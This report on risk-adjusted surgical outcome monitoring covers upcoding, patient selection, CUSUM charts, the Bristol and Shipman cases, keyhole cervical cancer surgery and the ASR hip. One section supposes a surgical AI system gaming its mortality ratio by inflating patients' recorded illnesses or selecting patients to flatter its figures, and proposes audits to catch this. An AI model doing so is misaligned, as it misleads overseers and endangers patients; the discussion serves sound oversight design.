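Upcoding means recording patients as sicker than they are, or operations as more serious, which raises the expected number of deaths. In the discussion printed with *EuroSCORE II*, Nashef accepted that all models are open to gaming and that a surgeon could fairly easily upgrade the recorded procedure. Suppose a surgeon records the valve patient described above as breathless at rest, calls the operation urgent and counts a minor addition to it as a second major procedure. The patient's predicted risk would rise from 1.5% to 4.5%. With 100 such patients and three deaths, the surgeon's O/E ratio would fall from 2.0 to 0.67.

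It is often hard to tell whether such entries are dishonest, because a surgeon who starts to record every illness after years of leaving some out will raise the expected deaths in the same way. A fall in expected deaths can likewise make a ratio worse. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, studied an English hospital trust whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately and found that observed deaths had been steady while expected deaths had fallen. Any supervisor can easily make this check. If a surgeon's ratio improves while the crude death rate stays the same, either the patients have become sicker or the recording has changed.

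Hospitals can influence the count of observed deaths too. EuroSCORE II counts only deaths in the hospital that performed the operation, because fewer than half of patients had a known status at 90 days. Where hospitals had this information, 4.8% of patients had died before discharge and 6.0% within 90 days. A hospital can therefore lower its ratio of observed to expected deaths by transferring dying patients elsewhere.

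### Refusing risky patients

Surgeons can also improve their figures by declining to operate on the patients most likely to die. This became a serious concern after New York began publishing risk-adjusted death rates for coronary bypass surgery, for each hospital from December 1990 and for each surgeon from 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

The case for the reports is that deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found large improvements, and Peterson's group estimated that the reports had cut the 30-day death rate by 0.7 percentage points. Other researchers found that some poorly rated hospitals had changed their patient care and that highly rated ones had gained market share. But in a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier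 candidates for bypass.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this selection could explain the improvement. Using records of older Americans from 1987 to 1994, they compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They studied everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, as well as patients who had bypass surgery, because surgeons can decline to operate on a patient but can't control who has a heart attack.

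The researchers used hospital spending in the year before admission as a measure of how sick patients already were. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and barely changed among bypass patients in other states. Among heart-attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania had evidently shifted towards healthier patients.

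Among bypass patients, the reports seemed to cut deaths within a year by about one percentage point, in line with the earlier studies. Among all heart-attack patients, deaths rose by an estimated 0.45 points from a base of 33%, which was at most marginally significant. The sicker patients, who had been in hospital during the previous year, did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and they were less likely to have an angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the blocked artery with a balloon. One of the two main analyses also found about 0.8 points more deaths in this group, but the other found no significant change.

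The evidence that surgeons selected patients is strong, because the survey and the hospital records agree. The evidence that the reports did harm overall is weaker. Heart-failure readmissions rose by more than angioplasties fell, so lost procedures cannot fully explain the rise, and Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and unobserved changes in care contributed. They also found that more of the sicker heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which was a benefit. Their data cover at most the first four years of the reports, and they caution that the long-run effect could be positive. But the study does show that the death rate among treated patients can fall while outcomes for everyone who might have needed treatment stay the same or even get worse.

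Surgeons can have reason to avoid risky patients even when the risk model is accurate on average. If a surgeon's expected number of deaths is small, a few unlucky results among high-risk patients can put the surgeon at the bottom of the rankings, especially when the caseload is small. The damage to the surgeon's reputation may outweigh any credit for an equally lucky run.

In 2015, ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, published its Surgeon Scorecard, which used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to give complication rates for about 17,000 surgeons. Friedberg, Pronovost and Shahian published a critique of its methods through RAND the same year. Harrison and colleagues say that such initiatives may be welcome, but they report that critics called the analysis and presentation misleading, and they point to the low number of cases per surgeon.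 ProPublica's aim was reasonable, since patients otherwise have little information about individual surgeons, but risk adjustment doesn't reduce the noise in a rate based on few cases.

### When the system chooses its patients or writes its records

An AI system that plans or performs operations might also read patients' notes, list their illnesses and advise on who should have surgery. It would then influence its own expected number of deaths, so its O/E ratio could be misleading even without any intent to deceive. Suppose the system records every illness, while the surgeons record as incompletely as hospital B in the example from Mohammed and colleagues. Even if their patients and results were identical, the surgeons' ratio would be twice the system's.

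Training could make this worse. If developers reward a system for a low ratio of observed to expected deaths, it can earn the reward by preventing deaths or by adding illnesses to patients' records, which raises the number of expected deaths and is much easier to do.

Greater skill also makes patient selection harder to correct for. A system that predicts deaths better than the risk model can select patients whose risk the model overestimates. In the frailty example, it could halve its ratio through selection alone. Surgeons can do this too, but only to the extent that their judgement is better than the model. A refusal is not in itself a sign of gaming, since the system may have correctly judged that an operation would do more harm than good. To tell the two apart, supervisors need to know what happened to the patients it turned away.

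The simplest safeguard is for someone other than the system to record the patient's risk before the system decides anything. Nashef and colleagues list "resistance to falsification" among the features that a risk factor should have. Age and sex resist falsification, and laboratory results largely do too. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes a model for emergency patients that uses routine blood tests and vital signs instead of diagnoses, so differences in diagnostic coding cannot change the prediction. Every patient should have the same tests, because a system that decides which tests to order can still influence the record.

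Where the system must write part of the record, independent coders can check a random sample, which is much quicker than waiting for deaths. If one in ten of the system's high-risk labels were false, a random sample of 30 of those labels would include at least one false label about 96% of the time. The coders would need to work from scans, blood results and their own examination of the patient, because an audit that relied on the system's notes would only test whether the notes were consistent. They would also have to audit the surgeons' records the same way, or the comparison would still favour whoever recorded more illnesses.

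Correcting for selection requires following every patient who might have had the operation, including those the system refused. Dranove and colleagues did this with heart-attack patients, but it reduced their statistical power. Only 16% of older heart-attack patients had bypass surgery in 1994, so a one-percentage-point change in the death rate after surgery would appear as a change of 0.16 points in the whole group. Detecting the smaller change takes about 40 times as many patients, even before allowing for the higher death rate among heart-attack patients. A hospital could reduce the number needed by following only patients whose doctors had referred them for possible surgery, since a larger share of them would have the operation. But this would work only if the system had no say in the referrals.

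## How quickly can a running chart raise the alarm?

A running chart adds up evidence of worsening as each operation's result comes in, and signals when the total passes a set limit. If an operation has a 3% death rate and the odds of death double, a well-designed chart takes about 350 operations on average to signal. Most surgeons would need years to do that many, but a widely used AI system might need only hours. The delay would then come mostly from waiting to learn which patients had died.

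### Testing too rarely or too often

A hospital that reviews deaths once a year can take many months to notice a problem, and it can miss a bad run by averaging it with the better months around it. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns, 1998) studied 3,983 heart operations at St George's Hospital in London. After risk adjustment, the death rate did not differ significantly between calendar years. But when the researchers compared the latest operations with all the earlier ones, repeating the comparison after every case, the death rate crossed their warning limit twice. The first time, 27 of 313 patients had died, when the unit's earlier record predicted 16 deaths.

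These runs may still have been due to chance, because the researchers had tested thousands of times at the 1% level. If a hospital tests an average surgeon ten times at the 5% level as results accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with 100 tests it is about 37%. Poloniecki and colleagues acknowledge that, because of repeated testing, their limits have no known false-alarm rate.

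Statisticians had faced this problem in the Second World War, when factories wanted to check munitions continuously without stopping the line for every unlucky batch. They set the limits in advance at a level that allows for a test after every item.

### A surgeon's bad run

A surgeon worried about his own results made the first documented use of such a chart in surgery. *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures* (de Leval, Francois and colleagues, 1994) describes 104 babies born with their two main arteries connected the wrong way round. The surgeon, Marc de Leval, switched the arteries in all of them at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Only one of the first 52 died, but then patients 53, 55, 59, 63, 64, 67 and 68 died. He visited another hospital after patient 55 and again after patient 64, and retrained after patient 68 by copying every detail of another surgeon's method. One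 of the next 36 patients died.

If the true death rate had been 5%, the chance of seven deaths in those 16 operations would have been about six in a million. De Leval's team picked out the run after seeing it, but even allowing for the 89 places where a run of 16 could have started, the chance would have been below one in 1,000.

The team then worked out when a chart would have signalled a problem. They plotted total deaths against the number of operations and drew limits for telling a 5% death rate from a 2% one. The "alarm" limit, set at 95% confidence, was about 3.1 deaths plus 0.033 for each operation. The total crossed a lower "alert" limit at patient 59 and the alarm limit at patient 64. The surgeon had already become suspicious by patient 55, before the total crossed either limit. Even so, the chart might have brought the retraining forward by four patients, two of whom died.

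Counting near misses helped more. The team defined a near miss as having to put a baby back on the heart-lung machine after trying to take the baby off it. When the chart counted both deaths and near misses, the alert came at patient 49, before the run of deaths began, and the alarm came at patient 59.

A weakness of de Leval's chart was that the surgeon's good early results still counted in his favour when his results got worse. Without that credit, the same limits would have produced the alert at patient 55.

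### How a CUSUM chart works

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, removes that credit by never letting the total fall below zero. E. S. Page introduced the method for industry in 1954. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted it to patients with different risks.

Suppose a risk model gives a patient a probability p of dying, and the hospital wants to know whether the odds of death have been multiplied by R. If they have, the patient's probability of dying is Rp / (1 − p + Rp). After the operation, the chart compares how likely the result was under the two hypotheses by dividing the second probability by the first and taking the natural logarithm:

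score for a death = log[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

score for a survival = log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

Taking logarithms allows evidence from separate patients to be added. After each patient, the new total is the old total plus that patient's score, or zero if the sum is negative. The chart signals when the total reaches a threshold, h.

For a patient with a 3% risk and R = 2, a death adds 0.664 and a survival subtracts 0.030, so it takes about 22 survivals to cancel one death. With h = 4.5, a chart starting at zero would signal after seven deaths in a row. If the odds of death really have doubled, 5.8% of these patients die and the total rises by an average of 0.0108 per operation. At that rate, it would take about 400 operations to reach 4.5. The true average is closer to 350, because the total can't fall below zero.

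About 20 patients would have died by then, compared with about ten if nothing had changed. That is a heavy toll, but a different chart could do little to reduce it. For a given rate of false alarms, no other chart is faster on average at detecting the change this one is designed to detect. A surgeon who does 100 such operations a year would take three and a half years to do 350.

Risk adjustment matters as much for a running chart as for a yearly comparison. Steiner and colleagues tried their chart on 6,994 operations at a British heart unit, where 6.6% of patients died. An unadjusted chart signalled that the trainee surgeons, who lost only 2.5% of their patients, were unusually good and that one experienced surgeon was unusually bad. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had easy cases and the experienced surgeon had hard ones.

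### False alarms and delay

The average run length is the average number of operations before a chart signals. It should be long when results haven't changed, because any signal is then a false alarm, and short when results have worsened. The table gives average run lengths for R = 2 and h = 4.5, assuming all patients have the same risk.

| Expected risk of death | A death adds | A survival takes off | Average operations to a signal if the odds double | Average operations to a false alarm |
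|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.683 | 0.010 | 1,000 | 36,000 |
| 3% | 0.664 | 0.030 | 350 | 12,000 |
| 10% | 0.598 | 0.095 | 120 | 4,000 |

The same threshold gives false alarms nine times as often for patients at 10% risk as for patients at 1%, so a hospital has to choose a threshold to suit the patients it treats. If a surgeon starts taking riskier cases, false alarms will become more frequent even if the risk model is perfect. At the heart unit that Steiner and colleagues studied, a threshold of 4.5 gave a false alarm about every 9,600 operations, or roughly once in nine years.

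Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and lengthens the delay only modestly. For patients at 3% risk, raising it from 4.5 to 5.5 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and adds about 90 operations to the average delay.

### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals show what such charts might have achieved. From the 1980s until 1995, an unusually high proportion of babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more infants died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients, mostly older women, before his arrest in 1998.

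*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a close relative of the CUSUM to the Bristol and Shipman cases. At Bristol, the chart could have raised an alarm once the national heart surgery register for 1991 came out, when the unit still had several years of operations ahead of it. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and on which doctors the researchers compared him with, and the choice of comparison mattered far more than any refinement of the chart.

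An alarm on the earlier date would have come 13 years before Shipman's arrest, when most of his victims were still alive. But *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) points out that nobody had the necessary data on death rates among family doctors' patients in 1985. Records did exist from 1993, and a team at Imperial College London used them to chart 1,009 family doctors for the public inquiry into the murders. Shipman's chart crossed the limit about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, according to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital.

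Eleven other doctors also crossed the limit. Many of their patients lived in care homes, which probably explained the deaths. A chart that picks out a murderer can therefore still be wrong about most of the doctors it flags. At the same rate, charts for all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 320. *Following Shipman*, the Imperial team's own paper, reports that 33 of the 1,009 doctors crossed a more sensitive limit.

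### Charts that surgeons can read

A CUSUM total has no everyday meaning, so many hospitals prefer a variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), which plots expected deaths minus observed deaths. If a patient with a 3% risk survives, the line rises by 0.03, and if the patient dies, it falls by 0.97. A surgeon can read the height of the line as the number of lives saved or lost compared with the prediction.

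A VLAD has the drawbacks that it keeps the credit from good runs and has no natural limit for an alarm. *Debate*, an article comparing the methods, simulated VLADs and CUSUM charts with limits set to give similar false-alarm rates. When the true death rate was 2% instead of an expected 1%, 32% of CUSUMs were over the limit at the 200th patient, compared with 21% of VLADs. After six deaths in a row among patients at 10% risk, every CUSUM was over the limit, but only 32% of VLADs were. Steiner and colleagues found a similar gap between their own chart and a CUSUM built from simple differences between observed and expected deaths. Their chart took 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, and the simpler CUSUM took 485.

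Cordier, Prieur and Duclos, in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, combine the two in a chart that plots observed minus expected events, so the line rises when results are bad. A CUSUM running in the background colours the stretches where results changed significantly. They tested the chart on 45 surgeons in Lyon, counting major complications as well as deaths. One surgeon finished 145 operations with 2.5 fewer events than expected, but the CUSUM marked two bad stretches along the way, with about two and three extra events, and three good ones.

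Two of the good stretches began around the surgeon's return from holiday. Rest may have helped, but two or three events are weak evidence, and among 45 surgeons some such pattern is likely to appear by chance. The combined chart is easier to read than a CUSUM, but it is no better for distinguishing luck from skill.

### After the alarm

An alarm is a reason to investigate, starting with the easiest checks. Staff should first check the data for duplicated deaths, missing survivors or a change in how the hospital records cases. If the data are sound, they should ask whether the patients were sicker than the risk model estimated, as with the care homes. They should look for a fault in the surgery, anaesthesia or ward care only after ruling out these explanations. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths behind the signal and ask whether the surgeon should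 have operated at all, as well as whether the technique was good.

A hasty response can do harm. After his visits to the other hospital, de Leval used the drug phenoxybenzamine less often, as he had seen done there. His later analysis suggested that the drug had been protecting his patients and that its absence might explain about half of the extra risk during the bad run.

England now has a national system of this kind for maternity units. It charts stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies born at full term to detect when a unit's rate reaches twice the national rate. NHS England requires a unit's leaders to complete a safety check within eight working days of any signal. For the more serious red signal, someone from outside the organisation must review the check.

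NHS England also wrongly tells staff that a red signal means a 99% chance that the increase is real. According to its *Annex 4*, the red threshold has an average run length of 100 and the chart plots its total by month, so 100 units with no problem would together produce about one false red signal a month. If real deterioration is rarer than that, most red signals will be false. The safety check is still worthwhile, because it does little harm compared with missing a problem, but leaders who believe the 99% figure may look for someone to blame when no one is at fault.

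Trials disagree about whether charts improve care. In *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (2020), Duclos, Chollet and colleagues randomised 40 French surgical departments, with 155,362 patients, to receive charts or continue as usual. The combined rate of major complications and deaths fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the departments with charts (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), and the odds of death fell by 16% more. But those departments received charts only once a quarter, and they also had training days, team meetings and improvement plans. The trial therefore provides good evidence for the whole programme but little about the value of a fast alarm.

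*Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022) tested speed more directly in a trial at 29 American hospitals. The trial added weekly charts to the usual monitoring of infections across 237,704 operations. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 under the usual monitoring, and the investigations found many lapses in care. But infections did not fall; the rate was 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

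### When the cases arrive faster than the outcomes

An AI system that advises on who should have surgery could handle 400 cases in an hour, and one that operates across many hospitals could treat 1,000 patients a day. If each of those patients had a 3% risk of death, a chart with a threshold of 4.5 would give a false alarm every 12 days. Raising the threshold to 10.2 would cut false alarms to about one in ten years, and the chart would still detect a doubling in the odds of death within 900 operations, which is less than a day of surgery.

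Such a chart could also be designed to detect a rise of only 10% in the odds of death. Again with one false alarm in ten years, it would need about 37,000 operations, or 37 days. However, it would also raise the alarm if the risk model underestimated the odds by 10%, and models drift by more than that within a few years. With so many patients, errors in the model would replace chance as the main cause of false alarms.

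The wait for outcomes, rather than the number of operations, would now limit how fast the chart could signal. If the hospitals count deaths within 30 days and enter each patient only when the 30 days are over, the chart will have no data on a new version for its first month. The new version would operate on 30,000 patients in that time, and if it doubled the odds of death, about 850 more of them would die than under the old version. Entering deaths as they happen would let the chart signal sooner, but only for harm that kills quickly.

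Hospitals can limit the damage by slowing the release. They could give the new version to 900 patients, keep the old one for everyone else and wait a month before going further. A doubling of the odds would then cause about 25 extra deaths instead of 850. They could also return to the old version as soon as the chart signals and investigate afterwards, which is much easier with software than with a surgeon, whose career could suffer. A slower release also delays every real improvement by a month, or by longer if the harm takes longer to appear.

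## What happens when the harm appears years later?

Waiting a month before a wider release would catch harm that kills within weeks, but not a cancer that returns after three years or an artificial hip that wears out after five. Surgeons widely adopted keyhole surgery for early cervical cancer and a metal hip implant called the ASR because early results were good, then found out years later that both were hurting patients.

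### Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

The usual operation for early cervical cancer is a radical hysterectomy, in which the surgeon removes the uterus, the cervix, the top of the vagina and the tissue around them. In open surgery, the surgeon does this through a long cut in the abdomen. In the early 1990s, some surgeons began using keyhole surgery instead, working through several small cuts with a camera and either long instruments or a robot. Their patients lost less blood, needed fewer transfusions and went home sooner. Most studies of past patients found that the cancer returned no more often than after open surgery. By 2018, surgeons were doing nearly 75% of these operations by keyhole surgery, according to Houston Methodist's *Pivotal Cervical Cancer Study Finds Open Surgery Superior to Minimally Invasive Techniques*.

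The Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial was the first large randomised comparison of keyhole and open surgery for the disease. *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* (Röseler, Wolff and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. Between June 2008 and June 2017, 33 centres worldwide enrolled 631 women and randomly assigned 319 to keyhole surgery and 312 to open surgery. The researchers expected 90% of the women to be alive and free of cancer after 4.5 years. It was a non-inferiority trial, so keyhole surgery would pass if the results ruled out a rate more than 7.2 percentage points below that of open surgery.

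In June 2017, the trial's safety committee stopped it early because more women were dying in the keyhole group. Nineteen women in that group had died by the first published analysis, in 2018, compared with three in the open group. *LACC Trial* (Ramirez, Robledo and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results. The hazard ratio in the table compares the two groups' rates of relapse or death during follow-up.

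| After 4.5 years | Keyhole | Open | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive and free of cancer | 85.0% | 96% | 3.91 (2.02 to 7.58) |
| Alive | 90.6% | 96.2% | 2.71 (1.32 to 5.59) |

For every nine women assigned to keyhole instead of open surgery, about one more had relapsed or died. Disease-free survival was 6.3 to 15.8 percentage points lower with keyhole surgery (95% confidence interval), so keyhole surgery was clearly worse, rather than just not shown to be as good.

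In the 2018 analysis, the hazard ratio for death was 6.00. A trial that stops because of an alarming difference tends to exaggerate that difference, since chance has often inflated it. The final figure of 2.71 is therefore a better estimate, and it is still very large. Pedro Ramirez, who led the trial, told Houston Methodist that nobody who designed it had expected keyhole surgery to do worse.

The short-term results did not reveal the harm. *Cancer of the cervix uteri* (Bhatla, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) reports that complications occurred during 11% of operations with either method. A hospital that judged the harmful method by blood loss, complications and length of stay would have approved it. In the 2018 analysis, the gap in disease-free survival grew from 5.9 percentage points after three years to 10.6 points after 4.5 years.

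### Why earlier studies missed the harm

Röseler and colleagues compared the LACC results with three reviews covering 63 earlier studies. None found a significant difference between keyhole and open surgery in how often the cancer returned. One study found lower survival after keyhole surgery, but another found that 92.8% of keyhole patients were free of cancer after up to five years, compared with 81.3% of open-surgery patients. Apart from one small Chinese trial, the two systematic reviews relied on observational studies, in which surgeons and patients had chosen the method. Röseler and colleagues rated both at high risk of bias.

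Confounding could have hidden much of the harm if surgeons chose keyhole surgery for the easier cancers. *Outcomes of Laparoscopic Radical Hysterectomy in Ia1-Ib1 Cervical Cancer Patients* provides figures from three hospitals for estimating this effect. Low-risk tumours, meaning small, shallow ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, made up 47% of keyhole cases and 36% of open-surgery cases. Among women with high-risk tumours, 84.0% were alive without the cancer progressing five years after keyhole surgery, compared with 88.8% after open surgery. For low-risk tumours, the figures were 97.6% and 98.4%. Across all the women, they were about 90.4% and 92.3%, a gap of 1.9 points. If the keyhole patients had had the same mix of tumours as the open-surgery patients, the gap would have been about 3.4 points, so the easier cases hid almost half of it.

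Many hospitals also had too few patients to detect the harm. In a large American study by Melamed and colleagues, 9.1% of women died within four years of keyhole surgery and 5.3% within four years of open surgery. By the formula given earlier for comparing two death rates, a study would need about 720 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A hospital that compared 100 women in each group would probably find no significant difference.

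Unequal follow-up is another problem, because patients who had the newer method have usually had less time to relapse. *Oncologic Outcomes of Laparoscopic Radical Hysterectomy Incorporating Modified Tumor-Free Techniques* compares two forms of keyhole surgery, one with extra steps to contain the tumour. The cancer returned in 1.3% of patients who had the extra steps and 12.8% of the others, but median follow-up was 36 months for the first group and 67 for the second. In the first two years, 0.7% and 8.1% had relapsed or died. The technique with extra steps still looked much better, but the unequal follow-up had exaggerated its advantage.

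Observational studies can reveal this kind of harm if they are large and adjust well for differences between patients. Melamed's group matched similar women and found a death rate 1.65 times as high after keyhole surgery as after open surgery. Mulugeta-Gordon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in the Surgical Management of Cervical Cancer*, also cite a combined analysis of 15 studies and 9,419 women, in which the risk of recurrence was 70% higher after keyhole surgery. Researchers could probably have found the harm sooner by pooling records, though they might have underestimated it.

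Individual surgeons had little chance of noticing the harm. Röseler and colleagues interviewed five experts from three large European centres, none of whom knew of a significantly higher recurrence rate after keyhole surgery. One would expect this even if the harm was real. At the death rates in Melamed's study, a centre that performed 30 keyhole operations a year would have about one extra death among each year's patients over the next four years.

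### What might have caused it, and objections to the trial

The leading explanation is that keyhole surgery spills tumour cells into the abdomen. Many surgeons moved the uterus with a manipulator, an instrument inserted through the cervix, where it can press on or break the tumour. The surgeon may also expose the tumour to the abdomen when cutting through the vagina, and the gas that inflates the abdomen could spread loose cells. Spillage might explain why keyhole surgery appeared safe for cancer of the womb lining, which is usually enclosed within the uterus.

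The pattern of recurrences in the LACC trial fits this theory. Bhatla and colleagues report that seven of 24 recurrences in the keyhole group involved several sites in the abdomen as well as the pelvis, while recurrences after open surgery were most often at the top of the vagina. They also describe SUCCOR, a European study of 1,272 women. The risk of relapse when surgeons used a manipulator was 2.76 times the risk after open surgery. When surgeons closed the vagina over the tumour before removing it, the estimated ratio was 0.63, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 2.59. Closing the vagina is therefore promising but unproven, and surgeons who took this precaution may also have been more careful in other ways.

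Critics of the trial argued that its surgeons were too inexperienced, since they needed only ten previous keyhole operations to take part. Inexperience may have increased the harm. But a method that is safe only when the best surgeons use it can still hurt many patients once ordinary hospitals adopt it. Critics also pointed out that only 50 of the 319 women in the keyhole group had robot-assisted surgery, which some surgeons believe is more precise. Mulugeta-Gordon and colleagues note, however, that most keyhole operations in Melamed's study were robotic, and those patients also died more often.

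Another complaint was that the follow-up in 2018 was too short and might have missed later recurrences after open surgery. The final analysis largely answers this complaint, because the gap remained after 4.5 years. Doubt about tumours smaller than 2 cm is more reasonable, because the evidence conflicts. SUCCOR found no difference between the methods, but in an American study these tumours returned in 11.5% of women after keyhole surgery and 4.4% after open surgery.

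The trial led American and European guidelines to stop favouring keyhole surgery, and *Laparoscopic Lymph Node Assessment Prior to Open Radical Hysterectomy* describes open surgery as once again the preferred approach. But some doctors kept recommending keyhole surgery. Ramirez said that five years after the guidelines changed, he was still seeing patients whose doctors had called it the better choice and whose curable cancers had since spread.

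### The trials that followed

Several trials are now testing whether safer techniques can remove the danger. The RACC trial, run mainly in Europe, compares robot-assisted with open surgery and bans the uterine manipulator. It has finished recruiting and has randomised 900 women. Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026) reports its first results, which appeared in October 2026. Complications occurred during 5.7% of robotic and 10.0% of open operations, but the share of patients with a complication in the next 30 days was almost the same, at 33.4% and 34.8%. The researchers warn against using these results to judge whether the robotic method is safe for treating cancer. Their main measure is survival without recurrence after five years, and they are still following the women.

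ROCC, a similar American trial, is still enrolling towards a target of 840 women and will measure disease-free survival after three years. In China, the three LAUNCH trials cover different stages of the disease. The first, *Laparoscopic or Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer(Stage IA1 With LVSI, IA2)*, plans to enrol 690 women and follow them for five years. It began in September 2021, and its public record still lists it as recruiting. No participant could complete five years of follow-up before September 2026.

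Surgeons won't know whether the new precautions work until these trials have results. If the harm in the LACC trial came from spilled cells, the precautions may already have solved the problem. But early results were also reassuring before the LACC trial.

### The ASR hip

In 2003, DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling an artificial hip called the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR). Its ball and socket were both metal, which the manufacturer hoped would last longer in young, active patients. One version capped the patient's own bone, which surgeons call resurfacing, and the other, the ASR XL, replaced the top of the thigh bone. Surgeons implanted almost 100,000 worldwide, about 10,000 of them in the UK.

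European rules let DePuy sell the ASR without a new clinical trial, on the grounds that it was similar to implants already in use. But its design caused the metal surfaces to wear quickly, releasing particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Many patients needed a revision, a second operation to replace part or all of the implant. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) traces how long it took for the harm to become public and lead to action.

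| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | DePuy introduces the ASR |
| 2007 | The Australian registry reports a high revision rate |
| 2008 | Researchers in the UK raise concerns at conferences and in journals |
| 2009 | The UK registry's annual report gives a 7.5% failure rate at three years for the resurfacing version |
| End of 2009 | The ASR leaves the market in Australia and New Zealand |
| April 2010 | The UK registry reports the ASR to the regulator, which issues a general alert about metal-on-metal hips |
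| 26 August 2010 | DePuy withdraws the ASR worldwide |

The British benchmark allowed 10% of hip implants to fail within ten years, which doctors commonly read as 1% a year. By that standard, a failure rate of 7.5% at three years was two and a half times the acceptable 3%. If the same rate applied to all 10,000 British patients, about 450 more than the benchmark allowed would have needed a revision within three years.

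DePuy first advised surgeons to change how they positioned the implant. Surgical technique was a plausible explanation, but researchers had identified excessive wear as a design problem from 2008 onwards, and there had been warnings of engineering faults in DePuy's internal studies. The company has never accepted that the implant was defective. In 2013, Johnson & Johnson offered about $2.47 billion to settle the claims of around 8,000 people in the United States.

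Wienroth and colleagues argue that the whole British system failed, because the regulator could have suspended use of the implant after the 2009 report. This seems right. In 2007 there was room for doubt, but by 2009 two countries' registries had shown high failure rates and engineers had explained the cause. British surgeons kept implanting the ASR until 2010, when the manufacturer, rather than the regulator, withdrew it.

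### How the Australian registry flags an implant

Australia's registry records 99% of the country's joint replacements and was the first to identify the ASR. Zhou, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Data Resource Profile*, describe its procedure for finding bad implants, which has three stages:

1. A computer program automatically flags any implant whose revision rate is more than twice the median for its class, if a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.
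2. The registry's clinical directors and statisticians investigate the flagged implant and adjust for differences between patients.
3. If the difference remains significant, an independent panel of orthopaedic surgeons decides whether to name the implant in the annual report. Representatives of the regulator may also take part.

In the automatic stage, the registry checks implants whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The later stages remove the false alarms this produces, but they take some time.

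The rule works well for large increases in the failure rate but often misses smaller ones. Suppose one in 100 implants of some class needs a revision each year. After 500 implant-years (500 patients followed for one year, or 250 for two), a typical model would have about five revisions, and the program would flag any model with 11 or more. A model with triple the usual rate would reach that number about 88% of the time, but one with 1.8 times the usual rate would reach it only 29% of the time. More data would make the milder case harder to catch, because the observed rate would settle near 1.8 times the usual rate, below the limit of twice that rate.

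Minimum case counts can also delay a warning. *Early Identification of Poorly Performing Implants in Michigan* (Frisch, Masini and colleagues, 2024) describes the Vanguard XP, an artificial knee that American regulators cleared in 2013. Michigan's registry names an implant in its annual report only after recording more than 500 cases, and it first reported on this knee in December 2019. By then 9.9% of the knees had needed a revision within three years, above the 3.5% limit that one rating panel uses. The manufacturer apparently stopped selling the knee in 2019. If the true rate were 3.5%, ten or more revisions among 100 patients would occur less than 1% of the time, so following 100 patients for three years could have revealed a problem this large.

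An early study of the same knee implant reported great short-term outcomes. Only two of the 146 knees had needed a revision, but the average follow-up was 12 months. To check whether the surgeons were at fault, Frisch and colleagues also charted each surgeon's results over time. All 13 surgeons who used the implant had more failures while using it than before, and their results recovered after they stopped. This pattern points to the implant, or the difficulty of fitting it, rather than to a few poor surgeons.

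### Could better statistics have caught the ASR sooner?

Begun, MacGregor and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates*, tested a faster method on British records from 2004 to 2012. The method is a form of CUSUM chart that the registry could update every three months. To keep the standard current, the researchers recalculated the expected revision rate each quarter from the most popular implants of the time, adjusting for factors such as age, sex and joint materials. They set the chart to detect implants with 1.5 times the expected revision rate, and removed any implant it flagged from the comparison data.

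The chart flagged the ASR socket in the last quarter of 2009, a few months before the UK registry reported the implant in April 2010. The chart was further ahead of the registry on some other implants, including a metal socket that it flagged in 2012 and the registry identified in 2014.

Until the ASR was flagged, the comparison data included the ASR's own results. Of the 7,985 patients with resurfaced hips by then, 1,447 had an ASR socket. The ASR's failures had raised the expected failure rate for resurfacing, which made the ASR look less unusual. When the researchers removed the ASR from the data, the estimated risk of resurfacing fell. Refitting a risk model after most hospitals have adopted the same surgical AI system could hide harm in the same way.

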